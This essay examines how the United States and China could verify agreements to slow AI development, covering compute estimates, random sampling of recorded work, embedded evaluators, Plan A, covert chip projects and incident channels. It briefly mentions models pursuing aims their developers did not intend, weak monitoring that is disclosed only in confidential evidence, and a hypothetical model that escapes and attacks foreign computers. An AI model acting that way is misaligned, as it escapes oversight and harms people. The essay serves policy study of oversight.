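Inspectors can calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run without seeing the model. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. But this total includes all the cluster's work, not just training. If the developer says that a tenth of the total went into training and the rest served customers, inspectors need evidence of what the chips were computing.

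Regulators now get most of their evidence about AI development from the developers. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China have rules or initiatives that involve self-reporting, and argues that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. It also suggests hard-to-falsify audit trails, evidence from the hardware and protection for whistleblowers.

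#### Repeating part of the calculation

A rival could check a developer's records by repeating some of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, points out that negative claims are especially hard to verify, since a country can show what it did with one cluster more easily than it can show that it did nothing forbidden anywhere. The report describes a scheme in which simple verification devices go into each data centre, and both sides check a separate data centre that can run calculations without exposing the underlying information.

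In such a scheme, the devices might record a digital fingerprint of each piece of work, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would then choose some pieces at random, and the owner would send the full records to the shared data centre. Computers there would repeat the work, compare it with the fingerprints and report only whether it matches and obeys the rules.

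A small sample can catch a large violation. If 10 percent of the pieces of work break the rules, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent do, inspectors need about 300 checks for the same chance. But the sample can include only work that the devices recorded, so inspectors also need a reliable count of the chips. Chips do not always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding errors depend on the order of the steps. The checks have to tolerate these differences without leaving room for deception.

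Engineers are still developing verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by a group that builds verification tools, asks companies and governments which claims matter most to them, because some of the tools can check only one kind of claim. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a draft proposal by Cankaya for checking activity inside a data centre, intended for adversaries who do not trust each other at all. The Washington think tank IFP proposes a consortium to develop verification tools, along with test sites and a data centre where every relevant claim can be checked.

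A government that suddenly wanted an agreement would have little time to learn to trust new devices. It would probably begin with means its officials already understand, such as satellites, spies, export records and inspectors, and use them to monitor the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous training runs. Such an interim agreement could start sooner than one that relied on cryptographic proof, but inspectors would see more secrets.

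### Research by people and by AI

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model internally to improve later ones. To check this, an outsider would have to know when the model was finished, where it runs and what researchers ask it to do.

People building verification tools hope to show that the model running on a particular set of chips, for instance for internal research, has passed agreed tests, without revealing the questions put to it. This would not show whether the company uses the model to test safeguards or to design a successor. An inspector would have to look at the work itself, and even then the two purposes can overlap. A model that searches training code for errors may be making the next model both safer and more capable.

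A quota could be easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested limits on research computing in an interview published by 80000_Hours (2026), *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. For example, companies might have to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and could use the other 20 percent for research. Inspectors would then have to check only how much went to each and whether the customers were genuine. However, a company that doubled its stock of chips could still double its research.

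Algorithmic progress is even harder to limit because a better training method may be an idea that fits on one page. If new methods tripled the productivity of each operation every year, a training run at a fixed compute limit would achieve as much after two years as a run nine times its size does today. Negotiators would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level to cancel the gain, and they could not be sure how large the gain was. Inspectors might notice the large experiments that researchers use to confirm an idea, but not the idea or the small experiments that suggested it.

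People are probably the best source of evidence here. Suppose 100 people know about a secret research programme and each has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 63 percent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one exposure falls to 10 percent. Whistleblower protection would therefore give other countries more insight into American companies than into Chinese ones unless China offered protection that its researchers trusted.

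### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outsiders observe some of their AI development. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were given access in October similar to that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

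In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay matters little for a general safety study, but delaying a report about a breach of an agreement between developers would leave a rival less time to respond.

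Because METR works inside both companies, it could, without passing on any secrets, tell each whether the other was keeping a shared promise. Coe and Vaynman suggest this role for a trusted third party in arms control. METR would be most useful in this role between American companies. The Chinese government has less reason to rely on an American organisation whose access depends on the companies' consent, or on the auditors whom companies will hire under the White House Accord.

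METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to verify that a model is safe. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

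METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic.

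An evaluator with access to the right records can probably tell whether Anthropic waited 14 days, but METR's review suggests that even an evaluator with confidential evidence can't yet confirm that a model has no dangerous aims. An agreement to wait 60 days would therefore be easier to verify than an agreement to stop until models are safe, although the second is closer to the purpose of waiting. Scher and Thiergart make a similar compromise by considering limits on training computation, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what an inspector should accept as proof that a model is safe.

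### Plan A and the hidden project

The most detailed proposal to combine these methods is Plan A, which Kokotajlo and colleagues present in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China make a verified agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government still regulates its own companies but can also check what the other country's companies are doing.

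Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Some of this equipment does not exist yet. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start work on it now, including kits that would restrict existing data centres to serving models.

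The remaining 1 percent could support a covert project. Suppose one secret project had all of it, while the largest declared project had 10 percent of the world's total. A training run that took the declared project three months would take the secret one 30 months. Kokotajlo uses similar reasoning to argue that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

The argument depends on what the declared projects are allowed to do. Under Plan A they continue to improve, so the secret project has to advance faster than they do to catch up. If an agreement stopped all progress, even a very slow secret project would eventually take the lead. A slowdown can therefore tolerate more hidden chips than a complete halt can.

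The estimate that 99 percent of computing power could be declared may become less reassuring over time. If the world's computing power doubled every year and 1 percent stayed hidden, the hidden computing power after three years would equal 8 percent of today's total. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The estimate also does not show that governments would declare that much.

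#### Openness and reversibility

Plan A deals with algorithmic progress by making research public. Companies would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, while customers' conversations stayed private. This would remove much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because the research that inspectors might steal would already be public. In the running example, it would also reduce the first-mover gain, because others could soon follow. That is part of the plan's purpose, but the leading companies would have to give up much of their advantage.

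Openness also creates a problem for verification, because a covert project could use the published methods without discovering them itself. It would gain less than the declared projects as long as those projects had far more chips, so this part of the plan relies on an accurate chip count.

The build-up of chips during a pause makes Gan's agreement less stable. To address this, Plan A proposes making the new computing power easy to destroy if the agreement fails. Each country might control a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without starting a world war.

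This could return both countries to roughly their positions before the agreement, apart from hidden chips and whatever researchers had learned. It might also create the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described, if one country could disable the other's computers first and keep its own. The arrangement would have to ensure that neither country could protect its new data centres by striking first.

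Even with excellent sensors, people have to judge whether an unexpected power reading comes from an accounting error or a secret project, and governments under pressure may judge the same reading differently. According to 80000_Hours, the team behind the plan puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does, but considers the alternatives worse.

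### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, which is much less than any of these proposals would require. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the new AI discussions to the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. It warns that disputes over intent, access and verification could easily disrupt them.

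Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

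On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

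Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but this claim needs better confirmation. The same article says that Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards.

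It is unclear whether the formal dialogue took place in November as planned. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but five days later a Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for November.

#### What an incident channel can do

An alert channel between rivals does not verify anything by itself, because each alert comes from the party that has something to hide. It could still prevent some false alarms. If an American model escaped and attacked computers in China, an early explanation might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. A government that failed to report a serious incident would also risk its credibility if the other side found out.

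For this to work, both sides need to know what to report. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people involved in the talks, suggests that the two sides begin by defining what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side stays silent. Without such rules, each government could believe it had kept its word while the other felt deceived.

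Joint work on verification would be another modest step. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds research on verification well suited to cooperation between rivals. It cites as one precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The scientists tested the measuring equipment together, so neither country had to rely on the other's description of how well it worked.

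The Chinese scholar Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants researchers from both countries and elsewhere to work out how to check AI systems without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong also warns that verification cannot remove politics, because people still have to decide where to draw the red lines and what test data to use. Shih and colleagues discuss how rivals could carry out research and development that both trust. A device designed in one country alone might work perfectly but still be useless for an agreement if the other country suspected a back door.

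### Doubts about a deal, and slowing down without one

Many sceptics accept that the United States and China should talk about AI safety but doubt that they will slow down. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that they can still make the race safer, and that the United States has an interest in doing so even if it does not trust China or share its best models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices on topics such as cyberattacks, weapons and reliability. They would leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda, and would send technical experts along with senior officials so that the talks do not stall as a 2024 meeting in Geneva did.

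A narrow dialogue is more likely to survive the next trade dispute. But if it excludes computing power, it can't provide the information that either side would need before slowing its own development. Safety practices can also spread without changing the pace of development, so success in such talks would be weak evidence that an agreement to slow down was near.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, however well inspectors can verify it. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. Salib's argument fits the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a country far behind has less reason to match the leader's pause. A threat would make racing less attractive to China, but a promise to share benefits or let China catch up might do so with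 less risk of convincing Beijing that the United States aims to hold it back.

#### A head start as a substitute for trust

Others think the United States could begin without an agreement. *America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and questions whether China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, American regulation would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. Plan A's scenario puts the international agreement first, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it.

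How long the United States could pause before China caught up depends on how much China relies on American progress. Suppose China is six months behind. If its companies could advance at full speed on their own, they would catch up with a paused American industry in six months. If they could manage only half that speed without a leader to copy, they would need 12 months, as in Gan's example. American officials would also need time to notice that China was catching up and to restart development. If that took three months, the pause could last only three months in the first case and nine in the second.

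By contrast, josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues on game-theoretic grounds that slowing down alone does not work. In the running example, a country that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of being first, which gives a first-mover gain of 16. If the other country depended so heavily on that country's progress that the chance was 45 percent, the gain would fall to 4. At a shared harm of 20, the confidence threshold would fall from 80 to 20 percent. At a harm of 10, the threshold would be 40 percent, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

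A pause under American law would also be easier to verify than an international one. US officials can demand records and enter data centres without China's permission, and IFP proposes that the United States monitor computing power unilaterally. US officials would still need satellites and intelligence to follow Chinese progress, but only to measure how fast China was catching up, rather than to prove that it had no forbidden project.

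This advantage shrinks as China catches up. If the lone restrainer's chance of being first fell back from 45 to 30 percent during the pause, the threshold at a harm of 20 would return to 80 percent. Lifland estimates that very low risk would require many years of slower development, so his estimate is a serious objection to relying on the American lead alone. A few months could still be enough for the United States to test monitoring equipment in American data centres and show Chinese inspectors how it works before asking China to install the same equipment.
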